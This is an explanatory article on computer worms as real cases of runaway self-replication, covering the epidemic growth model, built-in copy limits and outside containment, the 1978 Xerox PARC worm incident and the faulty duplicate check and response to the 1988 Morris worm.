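# Computer worms as real cases of runaway self-replication

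## What a computer worm is and how its spread is measured

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, over a network or on removable drives, without attaching itself to another program. After release it needs no help from its author, because each copy looks for more machines and starts more copies there. Researchers at Xerox PARC, who described their own experimental worms in 1982, took the name from the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. In November 1988 a worm disrupted the Internet for days, when the network had about 60,000 computers. In July 2001 another worm, Code Red, infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Worms are the best-documented artificial replicators to have escaped their makers' control, because analysts have captured copies of many of them, taken the code apart and counted the infected machines.

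### Worm, virus and host

The usual definition of a worm goes back to the 1988 incident. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) defined a worm as a program that can run independently and pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. He defined a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when one of them runs. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, repeats the definition of a worm almost unchanged and adds that a worm may consume a system's resources destructively. Viruses tend to spread more slowly than many worms, whose speed depends on the network, because a virus often has to wait until a person opens a file or starts a program.

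A host is a machine on which a worm can run, but the first analysts of the 1988 program disagreed over what counted as its host. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the program a virus and asked what in a computer system corresponds to a biological host. They ruled out the network because the program had attacked particular machines on it, and stored programs because it had modified none. Whole computers seemed more promising to them, but the available definition of a worm was a program that enters a workstation and disables it, and many infected machines had kept working. They settled on processes, which are running programs. The 1988 program had entered through a background process and exploited it to create a new process, which then tried to reproduce, much as a virus uses the machinery of a cell.

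Spafford replied that the terms were for computer professionals, who would have little use for a definition based on a biological analogy that required knowledge of lysogenic viruses. He also rejected another argument for "virus", from people who reserved "worm" for harmless programs such as those at PARC. Intent and effect are hard to judge from outside, so he named programs by how they spread.

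The disagreement over how to separate worms from viruses never quite ended. Szor, in *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005), treats worms as a subclass of viruses, and Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, concede that the line is not sharp. The distinction now matters less to people who clean up infections. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, advise organisations not to spend much time on the classic categories, because most malicious programs mix several methods and the response is largely the same for all. Spafford's criterion is still the useful one for studying self-replication, because it identifies programs that carry everything they need to make the next copy, and it classes the 1988 program as a worm.

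A patch is a software update that removes the flaw a worm uses. A variant is an altered version of a worm, made by its author or someone else. A botnet is a set of infected hosts that can take orders from an operator. An operator who can send orders to a worm's copies may also be able to order them to stop, but many worms build no botnet.

### The cycle that every worm repeats

Every worm has to find a host, get into it and start a copy running. Weaver and colleagues classify worms by how they perform these steps, which they call target discovery, carrier and activation.

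The crudest way for a worm to find hosts is scanning, or trying network addresses in order or at random. Most attempts find no host, but scanning requires no knowledge of the network. Other worms use a list that their author compiled in advance, or information about neighbouring machines found on an infected host, as the 1988 worm did. A few send no probes and wait for other machines to contact them.

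A worm may enter a machine through a flaw in a network service, a guessed password or an existing trust relationship between two machines. Some worms send all their code in the same exchange, while others first send a small piece that fetches the rest over a second connection.

How fast a worm spreads often depends on what starts each new copy. A worm that needs a person to open an attachment may sit idle for days. One that waits for a restart or a login is usually quicker, and one that exploits an always-on service can run as soon as it arrives.

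A worm's payload is whatever it does on a host besides spreading. Weaver and colleagues report that worms most commonly have no payload or one that does not work. A plausible explanation they give is that a worm with a bug in its copying code usually fails to spread, so few people ever encounter it, while a worm with a bug in its payload spreads just as well. Worms without a payload can still do a good deal of harm through the traffic and machine load they create, as happened in 1988 and with the Slammer worm in 2003.

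### The growth equation

The mathematics of this cycle is older than computers. In 2003 Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, applied to worms a standard model from epidemiology, in which every individual is either susceptible or infected:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here *t* is time and *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable population, which consists of all reachable hosts that the worm can infect. If *I* of the *N* vulnerable hosts are infected, then *i* = *I*/*N*. The left-hand side, di/dt, is the rate at which this share grows. The contact rate β is the average number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host reaches per unit of time. The equation includes the factor *i* because more infected hosts send more probes. The factor (1 − *i*) is the uninfected share of the vulnerable population, and so the chance that contact with a vulnerable host causes a new infection.

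The older Internet address system has 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If a worm picks addresses at random and each infected host sends *r* probes per unit of time, a host reaches vulnerable machines at the rate β = *rN*/2³², where *N* is the number of vulnerable machines. Doubling either *r* or *N* therefore doubles β.

The doubling time comes from the early phase. While *i* is close to zero, (1 − *i*) is close to 1 and the equation reduces to di/dt ≈ βi. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so *i*(*t*) = *i*(0)e^(βt), where *i*(0) is the share infected at the start. The share has doubled after a time *d* for which e^(βd) = 2. Taking logarithms on both sides gives

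d = ln 2/β ≈ 0.693/β

Early in an outbreak, the average time it takes for the number of infected hosts to double does not depend on the share already infected. Going from 10 infected hosts to 20 takes as long on average as going from 100 to 200.

Later, the factor (1 − *i*) is no longer close to 1. More probes reach hosts that already run the worm, so growth becomes slower than exponential. The number of new infections per hour peaks when half the vulnerable population is infected, then falls towards zero. The full solution is an S-shaped curve, *i*(*t*) = e^(β(t−T))/(1 + e^(β(t−T))), where *T* is the time at which half the vulnerable population is infected.

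Suppose a worm starts from a single infected host in a closed network of 100,000 addresses, 1,000 of which belong to vulnerable hosts, and each infected host probes 100 addresses an hour at random. One probe in a hundred reaches a vulnerable host, so each infected host at first infects about one more per hour. This rate, β, is therefore 1 per hour, and the number of infected hosts initially doubles every 0.693 hours, or about 42 minutes.

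| Hours after release | Infected hosts, by the equation | Infected hosts, if doubling never slowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 288 | 403 |
| 7 | 523 | 1,097 |
| 8 | 749 | 2,981 |
| 10 | 957 | 22,026 |
| 12 | 994 | 162,755 |

The two columns hardly differ for the first four hours, by the end of which about 5 percent of the vulnerable hosts are infected. Three hours later, more than half are infected. Patching 500 of the 1,000 hosts before the release would have protected those machines and also slowed the worm among the rest, lowering β to 0.5 per hour and raising the doubling time to 83 minutes.

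In their simulations of a worm like Code Red, Moore and colleagues assumed 360,000 vulnerable hosts and ten probes a second from each infected host. With those figures, the formulas above give a doubling time of just under 14 minutes.

Moore and colleagues name two limitations of the model. It does not directly represent worms that prefer nearby addresses, though they think a simple rescaling of β would mostly correct for this. It also describes an average outbreak, and a few lucky hits in the first minutes can put a real one far ahead of the average. After four simulated hours, the mean infected share was 55 percent, but they had to allow for 80 percent to cover 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks. The basic equation also assumes that no host recovers or is patched, so it suits the first hours of an outbreak better than the following weeks.

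The equation also counts infected hosts, but the damage may depend on the number of copies of the worm. Once every vulnerable host is infected, *i* stays at 1. If the worm keeps reinfecting the same machines, though, the number of copies on each machine keeps rising, and so does the load. Spafford describes this happening in 1988, when machines became so loaded with repeated infections that some could do no other work and some failed outright.

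### When a worm is runaway

A worm is runaway when it makes more copies or causes more load than the person who released it intended, or when that person can no longer stop the copies. The *worm* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, describes the 1988 worm as a "benign" one that got out of control, which refers to the first condition.

Some worms escape by mistake, so any copy beyond the author's own machines is more than the author wanted. Authors release others deliberately, with a plan for how far or how heavily the copies should spread, and the worms exceed it. Authors of a third group want their worms to spread without limit. The number of copies can hardly exceed that intention, so such a worm is runaway only if its load defeats the author's purpose or the author cannot call it back. It may show little about limits on copying, because its author may never have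 set any, but it does test containment.

Sorting cases this way means judging intent, which Spafford was right to distrust. The code provides some evidence of intent. Eichin and Rochlis found routines in the 1988 program for preventing repeated infection of the same machine, so the programmer must have wanted to limit the number of copies at least somewhat. But the routines were faulty, and a programmer's intent does not predict how many copies will run.

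### Limits inside the worm

A built-in limit is any part of a worm's own code meant to restrict its copying. Four kinds recur.

- A duplicate check tests whether a host already runs a copy, so that a second one can quit. It holds down the load on each host but does nothing to keep the worm off new ones.
- A copy counter stops copying after a set number of copies. If each copy keeps only its own count, the total can still grow exponentially: with a limit of three apiece, ten generations allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, copies in the last generation alone.
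- An expiry date stops or deletes the worm on a set day. It depends on the clock of every host being roughly right.
- A stop switch is an outside signal that makes copies stop when they detect it. Copies that cannot receive the signal carry on.

All four are part of the program being copied. The author has to get them right before release, usually without testing them on a network of realistic size, and anyone who makes a variant can remove them.

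### Containment from outside

Containment is action from outside the worm that slows or stops its spread. Moore and colleagues use the word only for measures that block traffic and classify patching as prevention or treatment, but in practice defenders use all of these together.

Filtering blocks the worm's traffic on its way to new hosts. Defenders can blacklist the addresses of infected machines, or they can block any message whose content matches the worm. Moore and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated Code Red outbreak, under the generous assumption that every uninfected host took part. They counted a method as successful if it held the outbreak to 1 percent of vulnerable hosts after 24 hours. Blacklisting succeeded only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, while content filtering worked with reaction times of up to two hours. Blacklisting has to be that fast because,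 with their parameters, an infected host early in an outbreak takes an average of just under 20 minutes (1/β) to reach another vulnerable one. A slower blacklist lets the typical infected host pass the worm on before the block takes effect. A content filter needs only one description of the worm to stop every copy, provided the copies all look alike.

Disconnection takes hosts or whole networks offline, and a milder form shuts down only the service the worm uses. Both can work immediately, but they also cut off whatever else travels over the connection. Spafford notes that in 1988, sites that had disconnected to quarantine themselves were harder to reach with the instructions for stopping the worm.

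A sinkhole is a server that defenders run at an address that infected hosts contact for commands. It can cut a botnet off from its operator and give defenders a rough count of the machines in it, but it does not remove the worm from the hosts.

Patching closes the flaw for good and shrinks the vulnerable population, but it is slow. During the Code Red outbreak, according to Moore and colleagues, most hosts took sixteen days to remove the flaw, and thousands still had it after six weeks. Such delays help leave a residual population, the infected hosts that remain after the main response has ended.

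## The Xerox PARC worm: an experiment that got out of control

In the late 1970s John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) wrote programs, called worms, that copied themselves to idle computers on the centre's network. Each worm was meant to run on a set number of machines, often only three or four, and replaced any copy it lost. One night the replacement mechanism went wrong, and about 100 computers had crashed by the time the staff stopped the worm.

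Shoch and Hupp first reported the experiment in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980) and gave the main account of it in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982). They do not date the incident, but Michael Hiltzik, who interviewed Shoch, places it in 1978 in his Los Angeles Times article *Computer Viruses Can Be Healthy for Innovation*.

### What the worm was for

PARC had more than 100 Altos, personal computers of its own design, on a local network called Ethernet. An Alto could hold only one program in memory at a time. *Worms and Distributed Computations* (Cox, 2008) notes that users therefore tended to close their programs before going home. At night the idle machines ran a memory test. Shoch and Hupp began to think of them as a single idle computer with 100 processors.

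Shoch also wanted about 100 Altos to send data at once so that he could measure congestion on the Ethernet, whose traffic he was studying for his doctorate. Loading the test program into each machine by hand would have taken hours. According to the Los Angeles Times, his first solution sent the program from one central point to every Alto that signaled it was free. He later gave each machine the ability to find others and pass the program on.

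That second step made the program a self-replicator, and it was not strictly necessary for the traffic test. Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* includes a common objection to "beneficial" viruses, collected from an online forum, that a program that does not replicate could do the same job with less risk. Shoch's central loader supports this objection as far as loading goes, but replication, unlike a central loader, let the program survive when any single machine failed. Shoch and Hupp used this in an "alarm clock" worm that telephoned users at times they had requested. Each machine in the worm held the full list of calls, so that one crash would not make someone miss a wake-up.

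Other worms displayed a cartoon on screens around the building or computed frames of an animation in parallel. The Ethernet tests eventually used as many as 120 machines.

### Segments and the intended size

Shoch and Hupp used "worm" for the whole computation, spread over several machines, and "segment" for the part running on one machine. Today, each segment would be called a copy of the worm.

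In the simplest design, every segment carried a number giving the worm's total size. If the worm was too small, a segment looked for another machine. It started from its own network address and worked upwards, sending each Alto a short message to check whether it was idle. The memory test that ran on unused Altos included a routine that replied that the machine was idle. The segment then sent the idle machine a request to restart over the network and load its new program from the segment. This program was normally a copy of the one the segment was running. The copy ran initialization code to set details such as its new machine's address, then joined the worm.

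Segments kept track of one another through regular status reports. In a worm of *n* segments, each reported to the other *n* − 1, so one round took *n*(*n* − 1) messages, or 6 for three segments and 9,900 for a hundred. For large jobs, Shoch and Hupp often preferred several small worms to one big one. If a segment stopped reporting for long enough, the others treated it as dead, removed it from their lists and assigned one segment to find a replacement.

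This rule limited how many segments could be alive at one time but, unlike a copy counter, did not limit how many the worm could start over its lifetime. Shoch and Hupp added a timer to their simplest worm that made each segment quit after a random interval, so that they could watch the others replace it. As long as new segments started properly and reported in, the worm stayed at its intended size no matter how often it lost a segment.

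Some people left disks spinning in idle machines, and a worm that wrote to one of those disks could have destroyed their files. Shoch and Hupp therefore built every worm without the software needed to operate a disk.

### The overnight incident

The small worm that caused the trouble was meant only to exercise the control mechanism. Shoch and his colleagues left it running and went home.

The next morning they found dozens of crashed Altos. The Los Angeles Times reports that this alarmed no one at first, because Altos in those years often crashed for no apparent reason. The pattern became clear when people restarted the machines. Each would run its memory test for a moment before the worm took it over, loaded its program and crashed it again. Restarting did not help because an Alto running its memory test was idle and so accepted requests from the worm.

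Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that its initialization code no longer ran properly. Each new segment would then crash before it could join the worm, and the surviving segments would move on to the next idle Alto and crash that one too. The size limit was still in effect, but the worm kept trying more machines because no new segment ever joined to bring it up to that size.

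This explanation was a guess, and nobody established exactly when or why the corruption happened. Bontchev says the failure occurred because the programs could not verify their own integrity as they replicated. If the guess is right, testing each copy before it started might well have prevented the crashes.

If the guess is right, the outbreak also did not grow exponentially. A crashed Alto could not send copies to others, so all the damage came from the segments that were still working, each crashing one machine after another. The number of crashed machines would have risen roughly steadily through the night. A fault that made surplus copies that could still spread could have used up the idle machines much faster.

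The surviving segments were hard to find because the building was large, nothing showed which machines were still running the worm, and some of the Altos were in rooms that were locked that morning.

Shoch and Hupp had vaguely worried about something like this and had built an emergency stop into the worm. They used a separate control program to send a special packet (a short message) over the network, instructing every running worm to stop, whatever it was doing. All worm activity ceased, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

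### What the stop cost

Shoch and Hupp report no lost work. The worm had taken over only idle machines, and it had no disk software, so it could not damage stored files. They knew of no case in which any of their worms had tried to write to a local disk.

The crashes made some work for the staff. An Alto with no program running could not use the network, so someone had to walk to each crashed machine to restart it. The stop packet also shut down every worm on the network, including healthy ones. This mattered little for a test worm with no other task, but an alarm clock worm that received the same packet would probably have failed to make its calls.

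### What they concluded about growth

Shoch and Hupp wrote that the biggest problem in managing a worm was controlling its growth while keeping its behaviour stable. Some of their control procedures overreacted. They might treat a segment as dead after a single lost packet and start another, which left the worm with one segment too many if the old one was still running. Other procedures reacted too slowly and left worms with too few machines, and some of those worms died out.

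Shoch and Hupp also identified two ways a worm could grow too large without any corruption of its code. One was a connection that worked in only one direction. If machine A could reach machine B but B could not reach A, the segment on B might detect nothing wrong, while the segment on A would receive no reports from B and start searching for a replacement.

The other was a temporary break in the network. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the repeater in the middle. Each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement on an idle machine. When the repeater is reconnected, the worm has four segments instead of two. More generally, if a break leaves at least one segment of an *n*-segment worm in each of *k* separate parts of the network, and each part has enough idle machines, the total can reach *kn*. This happens even though every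 segment follows its rule correctly, because a segment cannot distinguish a dead partner from an unreachable one.

To keep worms under control, Shoch and Hupp had the segments exchange more data and check it more carefully. A segment that kept having trouble receiving reports from the others would treat itself as faulty and shut down, whereas segments had previously tended to treat silence as a sign that another segment was missing. Shoch and Hupp also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network. If a worm grew beyond certain limits, the watcher could automatically cut it back or shut it down, so controlling a worm left running overnight no longer depended on someone noticing the problem in the morning. The watcher also kept a log that could be used to work out what had gone wrong.

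Shoch and Hupp write that after the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, some for weeks and one for more than a month. Bontchev says instead that worms left running overnight often got out of control, which forced the two researchers to end the experiments. Shoch and Hupp's firsthand account, published in 1982, mentions several unstable worms in the early tests but contradicts him on how the experiments ended. But they admitted that they did not yet fully understand the worms' growth, and described designing quick and stable control procedures as a challenging area.

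### The debt to Brunner

Shoch and Hupp quoted John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* at the start of their paper and again at the start of the section on control. In the first passage, a character boasts that nobody can kill his "tapeworm" while the network exists, because it replaces any segment that someone disables. The PARC worms did something similar on a small scale. Shoch and Hupp found Brunner's all-powerful tapeworm rather disturbing and thought it was far beyond what they could build.

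John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* gave Shoch and Hupp a name and a vivid picture of the danger more than a technique. They had earlier compared such programs to the monster in the film *The Blob*, which grows by absorbing whatever it meets, and a colleague had called them "vampire programs" because they came out at night. S. Weyer, whom Shoch and Hupp thank in the paper, pointed out the novel's relevance when they first experimented with programs that moved between machines. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates the computing sense of "worm" to 1975, the year of the novel, and according to the Jargon File, the word entered programmers' slang through PARC.

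The PARC worm had technical precedents on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet. In the early 1970s B. Thomas of Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, a demonstration program that moved between computers but ran on only one at a time. R. Tomlinson then made a version that sometimes copied itself as well. Another program, Reaper, moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. Markoff (1988) repeats the story as computer folklore in *The Computer Jam*, including the message that Creeper displayed: "I'm the creeper. Catch me if you can!" Spafford therefore describes the PARC programs as the first to be called worms, but not as the first self-replicating programs on a network.

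### Why the stop worked

Unlike Reaper, which had to find each copy of Creeper, the PARC staff could stop the worm without locating any segments, because every segment already contained code that obeyed the stop packet. Nobody could easily have added that code on the morning of the incident, when the surviving segments were on unknown machines. The staff were also somewhat lucky that the fault had spared the part of the program that received the packet. If it had disabled that part and left the copying intact, they would have had to search the building or shut down the network.

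The packet also had to reach every running segment, even behind locked doors, and it did because they were all on a single working network. The worm's authors worked at Xerox, which owned both the network and the machines, so they could act without first persuading another organisation. By contrast, Bontchev writes that after a general release, a self-replicating program may reach systems that its author never tested, including some that did not exist when the author wrote it.

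The design of the Altos helped to confine the worm. Nobody could seize control of a running Alto over the network. The machine had to accept a request to restart, and the worm had no way to break in. This restricted the worm to idle machines and let users reclaim their own. But because Altos accepted these requests, a faulty program had been able to crash so many of them in one night.

Shoch and Hupp wanted the worm gone, and nobody was hiding segments or releasing new versions that ignored the stop packet. They described no check on who had sent the packet, which hardly mattered among colleagues. Bontchev, who had open networks in mind, wanted such messages to carry a digital signature, because otherwise an attacker could shut down a program that people relied on. The next well-known failure to control the number of copies was the Morris worm of 1988, which had a faulty check for existing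 copies. It spread on a network shared by many organisations and entered machines through security flaws.

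## The Morris worm of 1988 and its faulty check for existing copies

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet. By morning it had overloaded machines at universities, research laboratories and military sites across the United States, largely because many were running several copies at once. Morris had written a check for existing copies to prevent this, but it failed. The worm had no equivalent of PARC's emergency stop, so he could not shut the copies down.

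Morris wanted to show how inadequate the network's security was, according to the federal appeals court ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991). He wanted the worm to spread widely but use so little of each machine's time that nobody would notice it. Several copies on one machine would have slowed it down and exposed the worm, so the check for duplicates helped keep the worm hidden as well as benefiting the machines' users.

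### How the worm got in and why it kept coming back

The worm could infect only two kinds of computer, Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines, and only if they ran versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. It had four ways in:

- a debugging feature that many sites had left switched on in the mail program sendmail;
- an error in finger, a service that gives out information about a machine's users;
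- lists of machines whose users could log in without a password;
- guessed passwords, for which it tried users' names, a built-in list of 432 words and the machine's own spelling dictionary.

Whichever method of entry worked, a short program arrived first and fetched the main files from the infecting machine. The worm then used the new host's compiler and linker to put itself together, so every arrival used some of the host's processor time, even if a copy was already running there.

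Copies of the worm reached the same machines repeatedly. Spafford (1988) points out in *The Internet Worm Program* that a new copy had no record of where other copies had been. It built its own list of targets from its host machine's files and network tables, and after twelve hours it deleted the entries for hosts it had marked as infected or immune, so it could try them again. The number of copies a machine ran therefore depended on what happened when a new copy arrived where one was already running.

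### How the check was supposed to work

Eichin and Rochlis call the copy already on the machine the listener and the new arrival the tester. The check ran as follows.

1. The tester tried to connect to the listener at a fixed point on the same machine.
2. If a listener answered, the two exchanged set numbers to confirm that both were copies of the worm.
3. Each picked a random number and sent it to the other. If the sum was even, the tester marked itself to quit. If it was odd, the listener did.
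4. If the tester survived, it became the new listener.

When two copies ran on a lightly loaded machine and no errors occurred, the check picked one at random to quit. Even then, the losing copy could spread first, because the main routine tried to infect other machines before it called the check.

### Where the check failed

One of the check's failures was deliberate, as each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping it. Copies that skipped the check also did not listen for later copies, so those could not find them and make them quit. Spafford called such copies "immortal".

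The other failures were mistakes, mostly in timing. If several copies reached a clean machine at about the same time, usually within 5 to 20 seconds of one another, each checked for a listener, found none, and tried to become the listener. Only one could succeed. The rest kept running without listening, so later arrivals could not detect them.

A similar failure could happen when a listener was already present. If two copies arrived together and the first won its coin toss, the listener closed its connections and prepared to quit. This cut off the second copy, which was waiting its turn. The second copy treated the broken connection as a failed check and kept running.

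The check also failed on slow machines. A copy waited only ten seconds for the other's random number, which could easily arrive too late on a busy machine. Eichin and Rochlis note that this was especially likely while the compiler was running, which happened whenever another copy of the worm arrived.

A listener could also be too busy to answer, because it responded to testers only during pauses in its other work. Spafford found no such pauses in the routine that tried every word in the machine's dictionary as a password. Another password routine was meant to pause after every ten accounts but never did, because its author had forgotten to advance the counter. A tester waited up to 300 seconds for the listener to identify itself, so a listener that spent longer than that on passwords would have seemed absent.

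Both analyses say that a copy kept running after such an error, but they differ slightly on what it did. According to Spafford, any error made the copy immortal. Eichin and Rochlis write that it assumed there was no listener and tried to become one itself.

Even when the check worked, the losing copy did not quit at once. The check only set a variable named "pleasequit", which had no effect until the copy had collected its lists of hosts and users and then, for every account, tried the obvious passwords followed by ten words from its built-in list. Between rounds of guessing, the copy kept trying to infect other machines. Early in the outbreak, someone suggested changing the system software so that this variable was set in every copy from the start. The change was easy to make but did almost nothing to stop the worm.

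The delay may have been intentional. Spafford thought the worm's author had let several copies run together for a while to spread the worm as far as possible, without understanding what this would do to the machines.

### How load produced more load

These faults reinforced one another. Extra copies slowed the machine, which caused more checks to time out. The copies that these checks missed then slowed the machine further.

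The delay in quitting could overload a machine even if no checks failed. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy marked to quit needs two minutes of processor time to finish its remaining work. If 30 copies are marked each hour, they need 60 minutes of processor time per hour, which is all that a machine with one processor has. With any further load, marked copies accumulate faster than they can finish.

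Duplicates also sped up the spread between machines. Each copy shuffled its list of targets, so two copies on one host tended to attack different machines. Eichin and Rochlis thought a host might spread the worm roughly in proportion to the number of copies it was running. If so, the contact rate β in the growth equation rose as duplicates accumulated. The additional infected machines then sent more copies back to machines that already had one.

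Spafford's other explanation for the overload is weaker. Whenever a copy failed to infect a more distant host, it turned to machines on its own local network, and he thought this had made copies there reinfect their neighbours repeatedly. But he also reports that a bug made the local routine return without attacking anything. Eichin and Rochlis also thought the routine had no chance of succeeding.

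The load could build up quickly. The usual measure was the load average, roughly the number of processes waiting to run. On a gateway machine at night, it was normally below 10. The worm infected the University of Utah's gateway at 11:49 pm, and within an hour, according to Spafford, the load average reached 100. Princeton's main machine crashed after its load average reached 68.

### Two accounts of "one in seven"

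The Second Circuit describes the one-in-seven rule differently from the people who analyzed the code. According to the court, the worm "asked" each computer whether it already had a copy, and copied itself there if the answer was "no" and also on every seventh "yes". *Who Let The Worms Out?*, in the trade magazine eWeek, follows the court documents and calls the ratio a fatal design flaw.

In the decompiled code, a new copy of the worm checked for existing copies only after it was already running on the machine. One time in seven, it skipped the check rather than overriding a positive result.

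Over many arrivals, both rules average one extra copy for every seven. But if "every seventh time" means a strict count, six arrivals could pass without leaving an extra copy, whereas under the random rule six arrivals have a 60 percent chance of leaving at least one. The court's description also leaves open whether an extra copy could lose a later check and quit. In the code it could not, because it had permanently stopped taking part in the checks.

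The worm's code is better evidence of what it did than the appeals court's opinion. Several groups decompiled the code, and the three versions that Spafford compared agreed in all but the smallest details. The judges did not need to get the mechanism exactly right, because the appeal concerned the wording of a statute. Their opinion is more useful on Morris's reasons, which could only be inferred from the code. According to the opinion, he feared that other programmers would stop the worm by making their computers falsely answer "yes" when it checked for an existing copy. Spafford had guessed much the same in 1988, before any trial, writing that someone might run a fake copy of the worm that told real ones to quit.

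Morris could not avoid a trade-off by choosing a different ratio. The worm could not distinguish a good fake from a real copy, so a rule that let new copies past fakes would let them past real copies just as often. A higher chance of skipping the check would get the worm past fakes sooner, but it would also overload infected machines sooner.

### What one in seven amounts to

Suppose that a host has one copy listening, that *n* more arrive, and that the check works whenever a copy performs it. Each arrival has a 1/7 chance of skipping the check, so *n* arrivals leave *n*/7 extra copies on average. They leave none only if all of them perform the check, which has a probability of (6/7)^*n*, or about 10 percent at *n* = 15.

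Suppose that the flaws also cause half of the checks to fail. An arriving copy then stays with probability 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/2) = 4/7, four times the 1/7 probability without failures. Nobody measured the true failure rate, which would have changed with the load.

| Later arrivals | Average extra copies, perfect check | Chance of no extra copy, perfect check | Average extra copies, if half the checks fail |
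|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 86% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 46% | 2.9 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 10% | 8.6 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 1% | 17 |
| 225 | 32 | practically zero | 129 |

The last row uses a count recorded during the outbreak. Spafford reports that one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts through the finger service between midnight and 7:30 am, all from machines at Cornell. The one-in-seven rule would have left 32 copies only if every attempt had succeeded. At that rate, 15 attempts took half an hour.

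Morris had counted on restarts to remove the extra copies. According to the Second Circuit, shutting down a computer killed the worm on it, and this typically happened every week or two. Weekly restarts would have kept the average below one extra copy only if a computer received fewer than seven arrivals a week, or about one a day. The Chicago machine logged seven attempts every 14 minutes. The court attributed the failure to Morris's underestimate of how often the worm would check the same computer for an existing copy.

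Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, but Utah's figures suggest that other causes contributed a lot. For the rule alone to add 90 immortal copies in an hour, about 630 copies would have had to arrive. That is one every six seconds, or 21 times the rate of attempts in Chicago. The comparison is rough because the load average includes compilers and other processes as well as copies of the worm. Still, much of the load probably came from failed checks, copies that had lost but not yet quit, and the work of building new copies.

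Testing would have revealed some of these faults. Eichin and Rochlis ran a program that did only the checking and listening, and confirmed that the check let multiple copies through. Spafford suspected that the worm's author had either not tested the code or released it too soon, though he conceded that testing more than its separate parts would not have been simple. A test on one machine can reveal a timing error, but it can't show how often copies will return to that machine, because that rate depends on the whole network.

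### The first night

The worm had left so many traces of itself that it was hard to miss, but people needed some time to work out what they were seeing. All times here are Eastern.

Staff at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on their gateway shortly after the worm infected it at 10:04 pm. By 11:40 they had identified two of the ways it got in and begun to shut down other network services as a precaution. At the MIT Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais spotted the worm that evening but mistook it for a runaway local program. His group killed the strange processes and went out for dinner. When they realised what it was, they shut off mail and cut the lab off from the campus network.

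At about half past two, Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center posted the first public alert, which began "We are under attack." At 3:10 Chesnais left a notice for users of the Media Lab's machine. He wrote that the lab would not accept or deliver outside mail until someone found a way to kill the virus and a way to tell everyone about it without using email.

By then Morris had seen the worm spreading much faster than he had expected, and had phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 Sudduth posted an anonymous warning. Donn Seeley's *Tour of the Worm* quotes from it: "Here is the gist of a message I got; I'm sorry." The warning listed three steps to stop the worm, including turning off or repairing the finger service. Nobody else is known to have found the flaw in finger by that hour, and no public description of it appeared until after 7 that evening. If the warning had arrived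 promptly, it could have given defenders a lead of almost sixteen hours.

The most useful message of the night was delayed because the machine that relayed it was off the network for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis say it was stuck there for 20 hours and took another six to reach MIT. The time stamps they print suggest a longer delay. The relay received the message at 3:47 am on Thursday, and the next machine recorded it at 11:23 pm Pacific time on Friday, nearly 47 hours later. Spafford's "well over 24 hours" fits the stamps better. By either count, most readers had already learned its contents from someone else when it arrived.

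### Containment that blocked the cure

Many sites turned off mail, as the Media Lab had. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm had other ways in, so these sites could still become infected. They also could no longer receive instructions by mail, and other sites that depended on them to forward messages lost those messages.

Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first repair shortly before 6 am on Thursday. He explained how to fix sendmail and recommended renaming the compiler and linker. Renaming them was the better measure, because the worm could not build itself on a new host without them, however it got in. Spafford, at Purdue University, could not read Bostic's message at first because the worm had overloaded the machines there. He thought they had a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. At 8:18 he forwarded the message to more than 30 administrators, most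 of whom had not yet heard of the worm. His copy to the University of Maryland arrived at 9 that night.

Other findings never got out at all or came too late:

- Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about 8 am, but the colleagues he wrote to did not read his mail for more than twelve hours.
- Two people at Purdue found the same flaw at 6 pm, and a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university.
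- Bostic's repairs for sendmail and finger, posted at 7:19 pm, became corrupted on the way, and many sites did not receive them until Friday.
- Berkeley and MIT knew that repairing sendmail was not enough, but nobody published this until Purdue found repaired machines infected again on Thursday afternoon, more than twelve hours later.

Disconnection caused only some of these failures. Others came from overload, ordinary mail trouble or people being too busy to share what they knew.

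At 11:30 am on Thursday the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail gateways between Milnet, the military network, and the Arpanet, the research network, and kept them closed until 11 am on Friday. The worm had infected machines at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory nearly twelve hours earlier, so the closure came too late to keep the worm off military machines, though it may have prevented some further infections.

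Complete disconnection was easy and, as Eichin and Rochlis acknowledge, it did protect a site. It was a reasonable choice for the Media Lab, because the worm was interfering with work there and doing without the network was only a minor problem. But disconnecting also affected others, who lost mail that would have passed through the site and anything its staff might have discovered. MIT as a whole and Berkeley stayed connected throughout. Their teams exchanged code early on Friday, 4 November. MIT finished decompiling the worm at about 5 am that day, and Berkeley finished at 9 am.

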